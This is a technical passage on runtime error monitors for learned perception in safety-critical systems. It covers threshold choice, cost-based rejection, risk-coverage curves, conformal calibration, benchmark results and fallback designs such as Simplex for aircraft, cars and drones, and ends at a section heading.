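Most learned error detectors give each prediction a score, and engineers must choose the threshold at which the system rejects a prediction. If higher scores mean an error is more likely, a lower threshold catches more errors and a higher one raises fewer false alarms. To set the threshold, engineers need labelled images that neither the network nor the detector was trained on.

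### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guérin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) defines three measures for this test. Safety gain is the share of test images with a correct alarm, and availability cost is the share with a false alarm. Residual hazard is the share on which the network is wrong and the monitor accepts the prediction. These definitions apply if all errors count equally.

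Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the network's error rate. The monitor's recall is the safety gain divided by that error rate, and its false-alarm rate is the availability cost divided by the share of correct predictions.

Suppose a network is wrong on 100 of 10,000 images. A detector catches 90% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the correct answers.

| | Detector rejects | Detector accepts | Total |
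|---|---|---|---|
| Network wrong | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Network right | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The safety gain is 0.009, the residual hazard is 0.001 and the availability cost is 0.0495. The detector removes nine-tenths of the errors, but only 90 of its 585 alarms (15%) correspond to actual errors.

### Why most alarms can be false

The detector raises so many false alarms because the network is right 99 times as often as it is wrong. With an error rate *e*, a recall *r* and a false-alarm rate *f*, the share of alarms that are right is

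re / (re + f(1 − e)).

The table keeps the same recall and false-alarm rate and changes only the network.

| Network's error rate | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 20%, as for the runway detector | 82% |
| 5% | 49% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

If engineers improve the network and leave the detector's recall and false-alarm rate unchanged, each alarm becomes less informative.

A watchdog's alarms are nearly always right, even though crashes are much rarer than wrong predictions. A crashed program sends nothing, while a healthy one is usually late by a fraction of a second at most, so engineers can set a time limit that healthy programs rarely exceed. If a program crashes once in 100 hours and a healthy one exceeds the limit once in 10,000 hours, about 99% of the alarms are right. The scores a learned detector gives to right and wrong predictions overlap much more, so no threshold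 separates them this well.

Written rules have the same difficulty when they measure something that varies gradually. *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models* (Kaakai and Raffi, 2023) describes rules that reject dark, overexposed or blurred photographs of welds at a Renault plant. When an independent laboratory tested the rules on 11,000 images, they caught 90 to 100% of the clearly degraded images, but only 68 to 79% of their alarms were for degraded images. These figures don't measure whether the network misjudged the weld, so the share of alarms that coincided with a wrong prediction could be much lower.

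### Chow's rule

Whether 495 false alarms are an acceptable price for catching 90 errors depends on what each outcome costs. Let *c*ₑ be the cost of accepting a wrong prediction and *c*ᵣ the cost of refusing a prediction. If a prediction has a probability *p* of being wrong, accepting it costs *pc*ₑ on average, so the system should refuse when

p > cᵣ / cₑ.

Under Chow's rule, if an undetected error is 20 times as bad as a refusal, the system should refuse any prediction with more than a 5% chance of being wrong.

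The next table applies these costs to the same 10,000 images, with each refusal costing 1. All three thresholds are hypothetical, and the middle one comes from the example.

| Threshold | Errors caught | False alarms | Total cost if an error costs 5 | If it costs 20 | If it costs 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alarms | 0 | 0 | 500 | 2,000 | 50,000 |
| High | 60 | 99 | **359** | 959 | 20,159 |
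| Middle | 90 | 495 | 635 | **785** | 5,585 |
| Low | 97 | 1,980 | 2,092 | 2,137 | **3,577** |

The best threshold, in bold, falls as errors become worse relative to refusals. If an error is 5 times as bad as a refusal, the middle threshold is worse than having no monitor. Lowering the threshold from high to middle adds 426 alarms, of which only 30 (7%) are correct, so it is worthwhile only if an error is more than about 14 times as bad as a refusal.

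Chow's rule needs a realistic value for *p*. Suppose a network is 97% confident in a group of predictions but right on only 90% of them. If the limit on the chance of error is 5%, the system accepts them all when it should refuse them. Temperature scaling can correct this kind of overconfidence. The harm a refusal causes can also change during operation. For a landing aircraft, a late handover is riskier than an early one, so the threshold should depend on the distance to the runway.

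Engineers often can't put numbers on these costs. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) describes an alternative used for detecting unusual inputs, in which engineers fix an acceptable false-alarm rate and catch as many unusual inputs as that rate allows. The same approach works for errors. For example, an airline could decide how many unnecessary handovers per 1,000 landings it will tolerate and derive the threshold from that number.

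### Risk-coverage curves

A risk-coverage curve shows the effect of every possible threshold. *Coverage* is the share of predictions that the system accepts, and *selective risk* is the error rate among them. The general definition in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) also allows some errors to count more than others. When all errors count equally, selective risk is the residual hazard divided by coverage.

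| Threshold | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| No alarms | 100% | 1.00% |
| High | 98.4% | 0.41% |
| Middle | 94.2% | 0.11% |
| Low | 79.2% | 0.04% |

Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, and a smaller area is better. But the area also depends on the network's accuracy. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) notes that an ensemble can have a lower curve than a single network just because it makes fewer errors, even if the two are equally good at detecting their own errors. Shin and Kim therefore subtract the smallest area possible at the network's accuracy from the measured area.

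The area also gives a lot of weight to a few very confident errors. If the most confident of 10,000 predictions is wrong, the selective risk is 100% when the system accepts only that prediction, and still at least 10% when it accepts ten. This one error adds about 14 times as much to the area as an error halfway down the ranking. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) proposes averaging the residual hazard over all levels of coverage instead, which reduces the factor of 14 to 2. For a network with accuracy *a*, this average is

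a(1 − a)(1 − AUROC) + (1 − a)²/2.

For any one network, this measure therefore puts detectors in the same order as the AUROC.

### A good AUROC with a poor threshold

The AUROC compares one correct prediction with one wrong one, so it doesn't depend on how rare errors are. *Empirical Optimal Risk to Quantify Model Trustworthiness for Failure Detection* (2023) warns that the AUROC can be misleading when the numbers of right and wrong predictions differ. In the example, 85% of the detector's alarms are false. Its AUROC is still about 0.98, close to the maximum of 1, if the scores of right and wrong predictions follow two normal curves of equal width.

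Two detectors with the same AUROC can also behave very differently at the threshold engineers need. Suppose detector A gives 60% of the errors higher scores than any correct prediction, but can't separate the other errors from correct predictions. Detector B gives every error a higher score than 60% of the correct predictions, but can't separate the errors from the remaining 40%. Both have an AUROC of 0.8.

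| Requirement | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1% false alarms | Catches 60% of errors | Catches 2.5% of errors |
| Catch 95% of errors | 88% false alarms | 38% false alarms |

A landing aircraft needs detector A, while detector B might suit a radiologist with time to recheck many X-rays.

*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), which tests detectors of unusual situations for learned controllers, reports the false-alarm rate at 95% detection alongside the AUROC. The same detector scored best on both measures for eight of nine kinds of anomaly. But the false-alarm rate at 95% detection describes only one threshold. In the example above, detector B scores better on this measure but would be nearly useless on the aircraft.

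### Conformal thresholds

Engineers usually set the threshold on a limited number of labelled images, and they want to know how well it will work on new ones. *TrustAgent-RFF* (2026), a paper on identifying radio transmitters, notes that conformal prediction uses held-out calibration data to give statistical guarantees. Suppose engineers want a detector to miss at most 10% of a network's errors:

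1. They collect 99 errors from held-out images and compute the detector's score for each.
2. They sort the scores and use the tenth lowest as the threshold.
3. During operation, the system rejects every prediction that scores at or above the threshold.

If a new error comes from the same source as the 99 errors, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. The detector misses the error only if its score is among the lowest ten, so the chance of a miss is 10%. This holds regardless of how the scores are distributed or how good the detector is.

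For that reason, the guarantee doesn't make a poor detector useful. A detector that assigns scores at random also misses only 10% of the errors, but it rejects about 90% of all predictions. Engineers still have to measure how often the detector raises false alarms.

The 10% is also an average over the calibration sets engineers might have collected. With 99 errors in the calibration set, the actual miss rate for a given threshold will usually be between 5 and 17%. The 10% also averages over all kinds of error. If four-fifths of the errors occur at midday and the rest at dusk, a detector that misses 2.5% of the midday errors can miss 40% of the dusk errors and still meet the guarantee.

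The calibration errors must also resemble those in operation. Ninety-nine errors from one landing approach are almost copies of each other and give little information about the next approach, so engineers should collect errors from many approaches. Fog, a new airport or a retrained network can invalidate the threshold. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) addresses data that have changed in an unknown way.

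A related method limits the error rate among accepted predictions. *ShiftGuard* uses it to choose among 315 acceptance rules with 95% confidence that the limit holds for all of them. If engineers test a single rule and it accepts 299 calibration images without an error, they can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 1%. If they test 315 rules, some with error rates above the limit may pass by chance. A standard correction divides the allowed 5% chance of a mistake by 315, so each rule needs 871 accepted images without an error. This guarantee, too, applies only to images like those in the calibration set.

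Thresholds chosen on one set of images can fail on others. Li, Sha and colleagues tested their thresholds on a new kind of unusual image. Their confidence threshold was 0.952, but 0.766 would have worked best, raising the score for precision and recall from 24.4 to 27.2. For their combined system, the best pair of thresholds would have raised the score from 26.0 to 31.9.

In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) trained a monitor to predict whether an object detector has missed a person. The monitor compares the detector's internal values with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision network. They set its threshold to give a 5% false-alarm rate on familiar photographs. In those photographs, the detector found 64.3% of the people overall and 84.5% of the people in images the monitor accepted. At the same threshold, the detector found 71.4% of the people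 in accepted images of bad weather, 29.5% in accepted sketches and 19.3% in accepted cartoons. The monitor therefore accepted many unfamiliar images in which the detector had missed people.

### Comparison with random alarms

A monitor should at least do better than one that raises alarms at random. Engineers can test this quickly by comparing the share of its alarms that are right with the network's error rate, which is the share that would be right by chance. In one of Guérin and colleagues' experiments, on small photographs with altered lighting, the network was wrong 32% of the time. A monitor that used the network's internal features had a safety gain of 0.074 and an availability cost of 0.154, so 32% of its alarms were right, no better than chance. A monitor that used an autoencoder's features did slightly better, at 38%.

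In a 2021 benchmark by Ferreira and colleagues, three monitors did no better than random alarms across the 79 data sets: one that tries to reconstruct the image, Henzinger and colleagues' feature boxes, and ODIN, which adjusts the network's confidence. The researchers scored the monitors with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if every decision is right, 0 for guessing and −1 if every decision is wrong. It penalizes false alarms heavily, so the detector that catches 90 of 100 errors scores only 0.36.

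Most of the published scores for detecting unusual images were close to zero, with some large exceptions. The reconstruction monitor scored 0.81 on traffic signs in heavy snow but −0.28 on the same signs in fog. The researchers also measured how each monitor affected the system on familiar images, where an alarm cancels the network's answer.

| Familiar images | Network alone | With reconstruction | With feature boxes | With ODIN |
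|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Photographs, 10 classes | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

All three monitors made the system worse because they rejected so many correct answers. The traffic-sign network was already very accurate, so the monitors had few errors to catch and many correct answers they could wrongly reject.

These results are now mainly of historical interest because the network was a LeNet, a simple design with about 100,000 parameters. The choice of thresholds matters even more. The reconstruction monitor rejected any image with an above-average reconstruction error for its class, which must include many ordinary images. ODIN's developers had set its threshold with the help of unusual images, but Ferreira and colleagues used only familiar ones, which they considered more realistic. They acknowledge that other thresholds would have given different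 results. The benchmark therefore shows that these monitors failed at those thresholds, but their scores may still have contained useful information. Even a perfect detector of unusual inputs would have missed the network's errors on familiar images.

The 2025 study *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* trained four monitors to predict whether a car's object detector would miss something, based on the weather, time of day, type of road and image quality. One of the four used fuzzy rules, which compare the current conditions with typical examples such as "clear, city street, daytime". A person can read these rules and use them to describe the operating domain. Two simple monitors in the study also did no better than chance. The last two columns below are calculated from the published measures.

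| Monitor | Safety gain | Availability cost | Share of alarms that were right | Share of images with a missed object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.202 | 0.236 | 46% | 40% |
| Naive Bayes | 0.185 | 0.208 | 47% | 47% |
| Decision tree | 0.193 | 0.206 | 48% | 41% |
| Neural network | 0.033 | 0.050 | 40% | 47% |
| Fuzzy rules | 0.018 | 0.014 | 55% | 41% |

The last column should be the same in every row because all the monitors watched the same object detector. It isn't, so small differences between the monitors mean little. The fuzzy rules had a higher share of correct alarms than any other monitor, but they caught only about 4% of the images with a missed object. These monitors had little information, since weather and brightness can't show which of two similar images the detector got wrong.

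### Larger and newer benchmarks

Detectors that use the network's confidence do much better than chance, and the newest benchmarks mainly test whether anything improves on confidence. Shin and Kim also judged the detectors in their 385 comparisons by the area under the risk-coverage curve, corrected for accuracy. Three detectors that use the network's internal features each came first in a few comparisons, but matched or beat plain confidence in only 130, 53 and 34 of the 385.

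Shin and Kim combined confidence with a distance measure, which again brought only small gains. They report three networks in detail. On the one where confidence worked worst, adding the distance measure reduced the average residual hazard across all levels of coverage from 155 to 153 per 1,000 images. The distance measure helps most where confidence ranks errors badly, so engineers can use ordinary validation images to predict whether adding it is worthwhile.

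*ODP-Bench* (2025) tests ten algorithms that estimate a network's overall accuracy on a new set of unlabelled images but don't identify which predictions are wrong. The benchmark covers 1,444 networks and 29 sets of images. The algorithms worked for some changes in the images, such as artificial blur and noise, but not for all the changes found in real data. The share of alarms that are correct depends on the network's error rate, so engineers need to update that rate when conditions change, but they can't rely on these algorithms to do it.

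### Weighting errors by harm

Counting all errors equally can give a false picture of safety. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) compares missing a car parked 50 metres away in the next lane with missing a car 10 metres ahead on a collision course. Standard accuracy measures give the two errors equal weight.

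Kaul and colleagues instead calculate how hard the car would have to brake. For a stationary obstacle at distance *R*, a speed *v* and a reaction time *t*, the required deceleration is

a = v² / (2(R − vt)).

The researchers score a missed object by the hardest braking it would require at any moment. A car travelling at 8 m/s with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds must brake at 0.7 m/s² to stop for an obstacle 50 metres ahead, but at 4.2 m/s² for one 10 metres ahead. They score an object that isn't there by the total speed the car would lose by braking for it. In one recording, a false object stayed on the road ahead for 19 seconds. Braking for it would never have been hard, but the car would have lost a total of 26 km/h.

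In two large driving datasets, 65 to 93% of the errors fell below the researchers' thresholds for a critical error. The calculation doesn't include lanes or traffic rules, and it can't show how the car would have reacted. Kaul and colleagues therefore recommend using it to find the errors that matter most, not to replace tests of the whole car.

Guérin and colleagues include harm in the three measures. In their general form, safety gain is the average improvement in a safety score when the monitor is on, and availability cost is the average loss in a task-progress score. They tested the measures in a driving simulator, where a pedestrian stepped out between parked cars. In 53 runs, they disturbed the camera images with effects such as smoke, rain and glare. The monitor stopped the car if the contrast was too low or if detection boxes appeared implausibly.

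| What counts | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and lost driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor caught about three-quarters of the wrong predictions with few false alarms. But it prevented only half of the accidents and cut most of the driving time. A single alarm ended a run, so even a low rate of false alarms could stop the car early.

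False alarms can also be dangerous. In another of their experiments, a drone had to choose an emergency landing area, and the monitor rejected areas that seemed to contain roads or buildings. If the monitor rejected every candidate, the drone stopped its motors and opened a parachute wherever it was, so rejecting the only safe area made the landing more dangerous. The safety gain was 0.805 when the researchers scored the monitor on each candidate area, but only 0.108 when they scored the place where the drone landed.

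Chow's rule can take harm into account if each possible mistake has its own penalty. Suppose a network reads a road sign as "speed limit 30". The penalty is 1,000 for missing a stop sign, 10 for missing a limit of 20, and 5 for a refusal.

| Probability of "30" | Of "20" | Of "stop" | Expected cost of accepting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 20.1 | Refuse |
| 0.90 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 2.0 | Accept |

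The system rejects the more confident prediction and accepts the less confident one because the first is more likely to be a misclassified stop sign. A threshold on confidence alone could not produce both decisions.

The danger of an error also depends on how long it lasts. Kaakai and Raffi argue that a single wrong prediction rarely causes an accident, because engineers design critical systems so that no single failure can. An error that persists is more dangerous because another part may fail in the meantime. In the fuzzy-rule study's example, the car's tracking software keeps following an object through a few missed detections but loses it after nine in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. Engineers should therefore test monitors on sequences of images as well as on separate images.

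The same study shows how hard it is to test for harmful errors. The object detector missed something in 40 to 47% of the images, but only about 0.4 to 0.6% of the images had an error that could lead to a collision with a stopped car ahead. The neural-network monitor caught about 85% of these errors, but it rejected more than three-quarters of all images to do so. The researchers drew a favourable conclusion about the fuzzy rules, but their own figures give the rules a safety gain of zero, which means the rules caught none of the dangerous errors.

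With roughly 2,300 test images, these percentages correspond to about 9 to 13 dangerous errors, too few to compare monitors reliably. If a test contains five dangerous errors and a monitor catches all of them, its true recall could still be as low as 48%, using a standard 95% confidence interval. If it catches 90 of 100, the interval runs from 82 to 95%. Engineers should therefore plan a test around the number of dangerous errors it will contain, and they may need a simulator to produce enough of them.

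## Combining rules and learned detectors in one system

Engineers usually run a learned error detector alongside written rules and must decide how the system responds to an alarm from either. How often the alarms are right affects which responses are safe.

### Three checks in a row

Dario and colleagues place three monitors one after another. The aircraft uses the runway box only if all three accept the image.

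1. Operating-domain rules compare the aircraft's position and attitude with the landing cone.
2. An input test compares the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and edges with those of the training images.
3. A model-reading detector compares values from the network's last layer with those from correct detections, using the feature-box method.

The domain rules and the input test don't need the network's output, so they can reject an image before the network runs. Developers choose training images to represent the domain, so an image from outside it needs no further check. The domain rules therefore come first.

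The order saves computing time and makes alarms easier to interpret. It doesn't affect which images the system accepts, since one alarm is enough to reject an image. Dario and colleagues also keep the network's internal values out of the input test, because an alarm based on those values could mean either that the image is unusual or that the network has misread an ordinary one.

### The runway experiment

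The researchers trained a small, fast object detector on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. The detector was wrong on 20.2% of the test images.

The first three columns of figures below come from Dario and colleagues. They did not compare their monitors with random rejection, so the last column is a separate calculation based on their results. Random rejection would be right 20.2% of the time, so its safety gain is 0.202 times the share of images it rejects.

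| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Safety gain of random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0 |
| Domain rules | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.041 |
| Input test | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.039 |
| Model-reading detector | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 0.021 |
| Domain rules and input test | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 0.070 |
| Domain rules and model-reading detector | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 0.056 |
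| Input test and model-reading detector | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.055 |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 0.082 |

Together, the monitors caught about half the errors but also rejected 41% of all images. Among the images they accepted, the error rate fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

Rejecting 41% of the images at random would have caught about 182 of the network's 447 errors, while the three monitors caught about 215. Most of this advantage came from the model-reading detector, which caught about 88 errors, compared with 47 for random rejection. The domain rules caught about 102, compared with 92, and the input test caught 91, compared with 85. These last two differences are so small that they could easily be due to chance.

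The domain rules did little better than chance because the network was wrong almost as often inside the landing cone (20%) as outside it (22%). The input test's limits of 1% would reject at most 4% of ordinary images, but it rejected 19% of these images, probably because the 22 training runways didn't cover the variety of the other 79. Without the input test, the other two monitors would have rejected only 28% of the images, and the error rate among accepted images would have been about the same, at 17.6%.

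Dario and colleagues argue that the monitors complement each other because their combined safety gain (0.097) is close to the sum of their separate gains (0.127). But three unrelated random monitors with the same rejection rates would come even closer, with a combined gain of 0.086 and a sum of 0.101. Gains that nearly add up are therefore weak evidence that each monitor detects a different kind of error.

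### Corrupted images

The researchers also added five kinds of corruption to the test images, each at three strengths. The aircraft's position data stayed the same, so the domain rules could not detect the corruption. The table shows five of the 15 settings.

| Corruption | Network's error rate | Images rejected by the input test | Errors caught by the input test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light noise | 32% | 99.8% | 100% |
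| Heavy noise | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Medium extra brightness | 45% | 98% | 99% |
| Light defocus blur | 25% | 34% | 30% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 19% | 16% |

Across all 15 settings, the input test caught about 82% of the errors and rejected about 76% of the images. In seven settings, it rejected at least 98%. With light noise, the network was still right on 68% of the images, but the system rejected almost all of those. Medium frosted blur nearly doubled the network's error rate, yet the input test rejected no more images than it did without corruption.

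Within a single setting, the input test was no better than chance at picking out the errors. Rejecting images at random, at the same rate in each setting, would also have caught about 82% of them. The test was useful only because it tended to reject more images in the settings where the network did worse. It can help a system decide when to stop relying on the camera, but it can't identify which foggy or noisy images the network has misread.

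The model-reading detector caught only 19% of the errors on corrupted images while rejecting 18% of the images. Under heavy noise, its safety gain was 0.047, compared with 0.108 for random rejection. One likely reason is that the detector examines the boxes the network draws, so it has nothing to examine when noise hides the runway and the network draws no box.

### Responses that suit a crash but not a wrong prediction

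Restarting the runway program or switching to a copy on another computer can help after the program crashes, but not when the network has put its box around a taxiway instead of the runway.

A drastic response can also be more dangerous than the error. Suppose an emergency stop on a motorway causes an accident one time in 100. The figures in this example are invented, except for 24%, which is the share of alarms from the three runway monitors together that were correct.

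| Alarm | Share of alarms that are right | Chance of an accident if the system ignores a real fault | Risk of ignoring the alarm | Risk of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watchdog: the vision program has crashed | 99% | 50% | 49.5% | 1% |
| Detector: the prediction may be wrong | 24% | 0.1% | 0.024% | 1% |

The car should stop when the watchdog raises an alarm, since a car without vision will soon hit something. But most wrong predictions are brief or harmless, so stopping at every alarm from the learned detector would be about 40 times as dangerous as ignoring those alarms.

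Frequent alarms can also make a fallback useless. If the runway system processed ten images a second and rejected 41% of them, it would raise about four alarms a second. If it handed control to the pilots at the first alarm, they would fly almost every approach themselves.

A milder response is to discard the rejected box and update the last accepted position with inertial sensors. An acceleration error of 0.05 m/s² alone would shift the calculated position by 0.1 metres after 2 seconds and 2.5 metres after 10. The aircraft could therefore tolerate a short run of alarms but would have to break off the approach if they continued.

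### A simple controller in reserve

The best-known fallback architecture is Simplex, which Lui Sha developed for control systems. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller without safety guarantees, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that selects which controller runs. Engineers originally used Simplex to test new controllers on safety-critical systems. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still proposes it as the basis for protecting systems with learned components.

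The monitor has to switch while the safe controller can still prevent an accident. The factory robot needs 1.5 metres to stop from 2 m/s, so the high-performance controller can drive it until the gap shrinks to that distance. If the backup braked only half as hard, it would need 2.5 metres and have to take over earlier. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes the same limit for Simplex in general. The high-performance controller can act freely only within the backup's certified safe region. The paper enlarges this region by switching between several backups.

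*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) explains that the monitor can return control once the system is safe and stable. A false alarm then causes only a short interruption, which matters when many alarms are false. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a learned switching rule that outperformed a human-designed one in a flight simulator, but its recovery controllers never returned control.

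Simplex normally protects against bad control decisions, but the safe controller can still fail if it relies on the same faulty network. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier design, Perception Simplex, that avoids this problem for missed obstacles. It uses a conventional lidar program, whose behaviour engineers can analyse mathematically, to look for obstacles without classifying them. If the network misses an obstacle that the car is about to hit, the safety layer stops the car.

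The lidar program is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance *x* if the obstacle's height is at least *kx* + *b*, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the program. Suppose *k* is 0.01 and *b* is 0.2 metres. The program is then guaranteed to detect an obstacle 0.7 metres high at any distance up to 50 metres. With a reaction time of 0.25 seconds and braking at 8 m/s², a car can stop within 50 metres from about 95 km/h, so the guarantee holds up to that speed. It covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away, and assumes that the sensors and brakes work.

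Perception Simplex can brake for an obstacle in an adjacent lane, even when the network has made no mistake. Bansal and colleagues reduce this unnecessary braking by giving the safety layer the network's estimate of the lanes. The car brakes for a missed obstacle in its own lane, releases the accelerator for one in an adjacent lane and does not respond to missed obstacles elsewhere.

Safety standards normally forbid such use of a learned component's output. The researchers prove that the guarantee against missed obstacles still holds if the lane estimate is correct and neither the lane detector nor the obstacle detector depends on the other. If both detectors are wrong, the new design can be riskier than the old one. In their test car, one network produces both outputs from the same camera and lidar, so a single cause could make both wrong.

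### Slowing down

Slowing down is a suitable response to frequent alarms because a single false alarm does very little harm. Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024) tested this response in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, using a simulated Cessna taxiing at 5 m/s. A network estimates from camera images how far the aircraft is from the runway's centreline and which way it is pointing, and a simple controller steers.

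The researchers calculated the positions and headings from which this system would eventually leave the runway. They then trained a detector on 240,000 images labelled "safe" or "failure" according to those results. Each label therefore depends on what happens to the aircraft, not on the size of the network's error. The controller steered back in time after some large errors, but some small ones led the aircraft off the runway.

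Each time the detector flags an image, the aircraft slows by 0.01 m/s. This reduced the share of starting states that led to failure by 42%, from 25.75% to 14.83%. The detector caught about 99% of the failure images on average, so the response may have been too weak to prevent the remaining failures. At 25 images a second, the aircraft needs 20 seconds and about 50 metres to stop. If it points 10 degrees away from the centreline throughout, it moves about 9 metres sideways, and the runway extends only 10 metres to either side. In another version, the aircraft steered by satellite position after an alarm, which also greatly reduced the failures.

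The researchers also chose a stricter threshold so that the detector would miss fewer failures. On a runway that wasn't in the training data, this raised recall from about 99.5% to 99.9% but lowered the share of images the detector classified correctly from about 83% to 71%. The extra false alarms may be acceptable when the response is as mild as 0.01 m/s, but they would not be if the response were an emergency stop.

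### Handing over and keeping a way out

In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) criticize earlier designs for assuming that handing over to a person is always safe. Automatic fallbacks can also create new hazards. For example, a delivery drone that lands as soon as its vision fails may come down on a busy road.

Their solution is to plan the fallback before any alarm. Engineers identify states in which the system can stay safe without its vision, such as standing still in a field. At every step, the controller plans its normal route together with an escape route to one of these states, and it takes the next step only if the escape route remains available. In a simulation, the drone slowed down before a road and crossed only when it had found a way to reach the far side without vision. A drone that waited for the alarm before looking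 for an escape route landed on the road.

The same idea applies to handing control to a pilot. The system should enter a part of the approach only if the pilot would still have time to take over there.

Sinha and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated taxiing aircraft that brakes to a stop after an alarm. They trained the vision network on clear mornings and then exposed it to rain, snow and darkness. The alarm went off when an autoencoder's reconstruction error exceeded a threshold based on 100 practice runs. The 900 test runs produced very few false alarms. When the researchers set the allowed risk at 10%, the aircraft stayed on the runway in every run, and over 80% of the stops kept it from leaving the runway.

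These results are much better than those for the runway detector, partly because the tests posed different problems. Heavy rain made the network's estimates much less accurate and also made the images look unusual, so detecting unusual inputs was a good way to detect errors, whereas the landing system's network made many of its errors on ordinary images. The taxiing aircraft also stayed stopped after an alarm, because the method doesn't yet allow a return to normal operation.

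### Correcting the estimate

A system can also allow for errors without raising an alarm. Miao, Darir and Mitra do this in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) for a simulated car that follows another. They compared about 5,000 of the vision system's readings with the true positions and trained a second network to estimate which true states could have produced a new reading. The car then acts on the riskiest of these states. For example, if the reading is a gap of 30 metres but the true gap could be anything from 22 to 36, the car drives as though it were 22.

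The researchers tested the car on three roads, in six kinds of weather and with three controllers, for a total of 54 scenarios. With perfect vision, the car completed all of them safely. With the original vision system, it left its lane or hit the other car in all 45 scenarios with bad weather. The correction made 33 of these safe, and journeys took only 2.8% longer on average than with perfect vision. In the other 12, the second network's set of possible states sometimes left out the true one. On separate test data, the set left out the true state about 9% of the time.

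The method also requires that an action that is safe in the riskiest state be safe in every other possible state. Braking for the nearest possible position of the car ahead meets this condition. Steering a landing aircraft may not, because if the aircraft could be on either side of the centreline, turning right would bring it closer to the line from one side but take it further away from the other.

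If the errors persist because conditions have changed, the system may need a new network. Fan and Lin (2025), in *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance*, retrain a simulated robot's network while a twin keeps making predictions. After the inputs changed, the old network was right more often than random guessing (68.6% against 50.1%), but the robot was less safe with it than with random guesses (78.6% against 81.2%). Random guesses probably helped because they made the robot wait more often. Retraining raised safety to 90.5%. The robot can check later whether a collision was coming, which provides labels for retraining. A landing aircraft has no such labels for its runway boxes unless another instrument supplies them.

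### A taxiing aircraft with several monitors

Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes a system that combines several of these responses. Its network estimates an aircraft's distance from the centreline for steering, and three other methods measure the same distance without a neural network:

- The satellite monitor adds up the aircraft's measured velocity over time, and the system normally prefers it.
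- The vision monitor finds the centreline with conventional edge and pattern detection. It takes over if the satellite signal is missing or less accurate, and it can also correct the satellite monitor's position.
- The inertial monitor adds up measured accelerations, starting from the best available position. The system uses it when both other monitors are unavailable.

A selector chooses the most trustworthy measurement. Another program predicts where the aircraft would stop, then commands normal speed, slow or halt. Slowing shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, so the aircraft blocks the runway less often. Software tools generated both programs from formal specifications, with proofs of correctness.

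The system also has a learned monitor, which checks whether the camera images resemble the training data. It helps decide whether the aircraft can return to normal speed after slowing or stopping. Unlike the input test in the landing system, it cannot stop the aircraft, so a false alarm can only delay a recovery. If it misses an error, the other monitors keep measuring the aircraft's position.

The developers tested the system with deliberately badly trained networks. One network, trained only on morning images, had to steer at 4 p.m. It steered unsafely without the monitors, but the aircraft slowed or stopped in time when they were used. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020) presents this as a demonstration, and the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal describes the defect as simulated. Such runs show that the mechanism works, but they don't measure how often it would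 fail. Warwick reports in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* that Boeing has demonstrated a machine-learning taxiing system on a real Cessna Caravan.

Cofer asks whether engineers can always build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network. On a runway they can, because the monitors only need to show that the aircraft is safely away from the edge, and stopping is usually safe. Landing is harder because a small position error matters more near the ground, and an aircraft in the air can't stop while its monitors get a better measurement.

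## Arguing that the monitored system is safe

An authority that approves aircraft needs to know how much safer a monitor makes the system. Engineers answer this in a *safety case*, a structured argument in which they list the dangerous failures, state how rare each must be and give evidence. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, they need about 30,000 representative tests without a failure, and for once in 100 million uses, about 300 million. They can sometimes support such claims with far less testing if the system has a simple monitor.

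### A monitor that may be perfect

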